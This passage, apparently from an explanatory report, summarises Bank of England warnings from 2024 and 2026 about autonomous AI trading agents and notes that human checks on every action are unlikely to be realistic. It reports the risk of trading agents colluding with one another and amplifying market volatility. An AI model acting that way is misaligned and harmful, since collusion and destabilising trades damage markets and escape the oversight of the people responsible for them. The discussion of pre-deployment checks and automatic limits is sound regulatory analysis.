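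Hall gave much the same warnings in November 2026 as in 2024. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports Hall's view that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* reports that Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, had said that summer that having a human check every action an agent takes was unlikely to be realistic. For a fast trading agent, much of the checking would therefore have to be done before deployment or by automatic limits.
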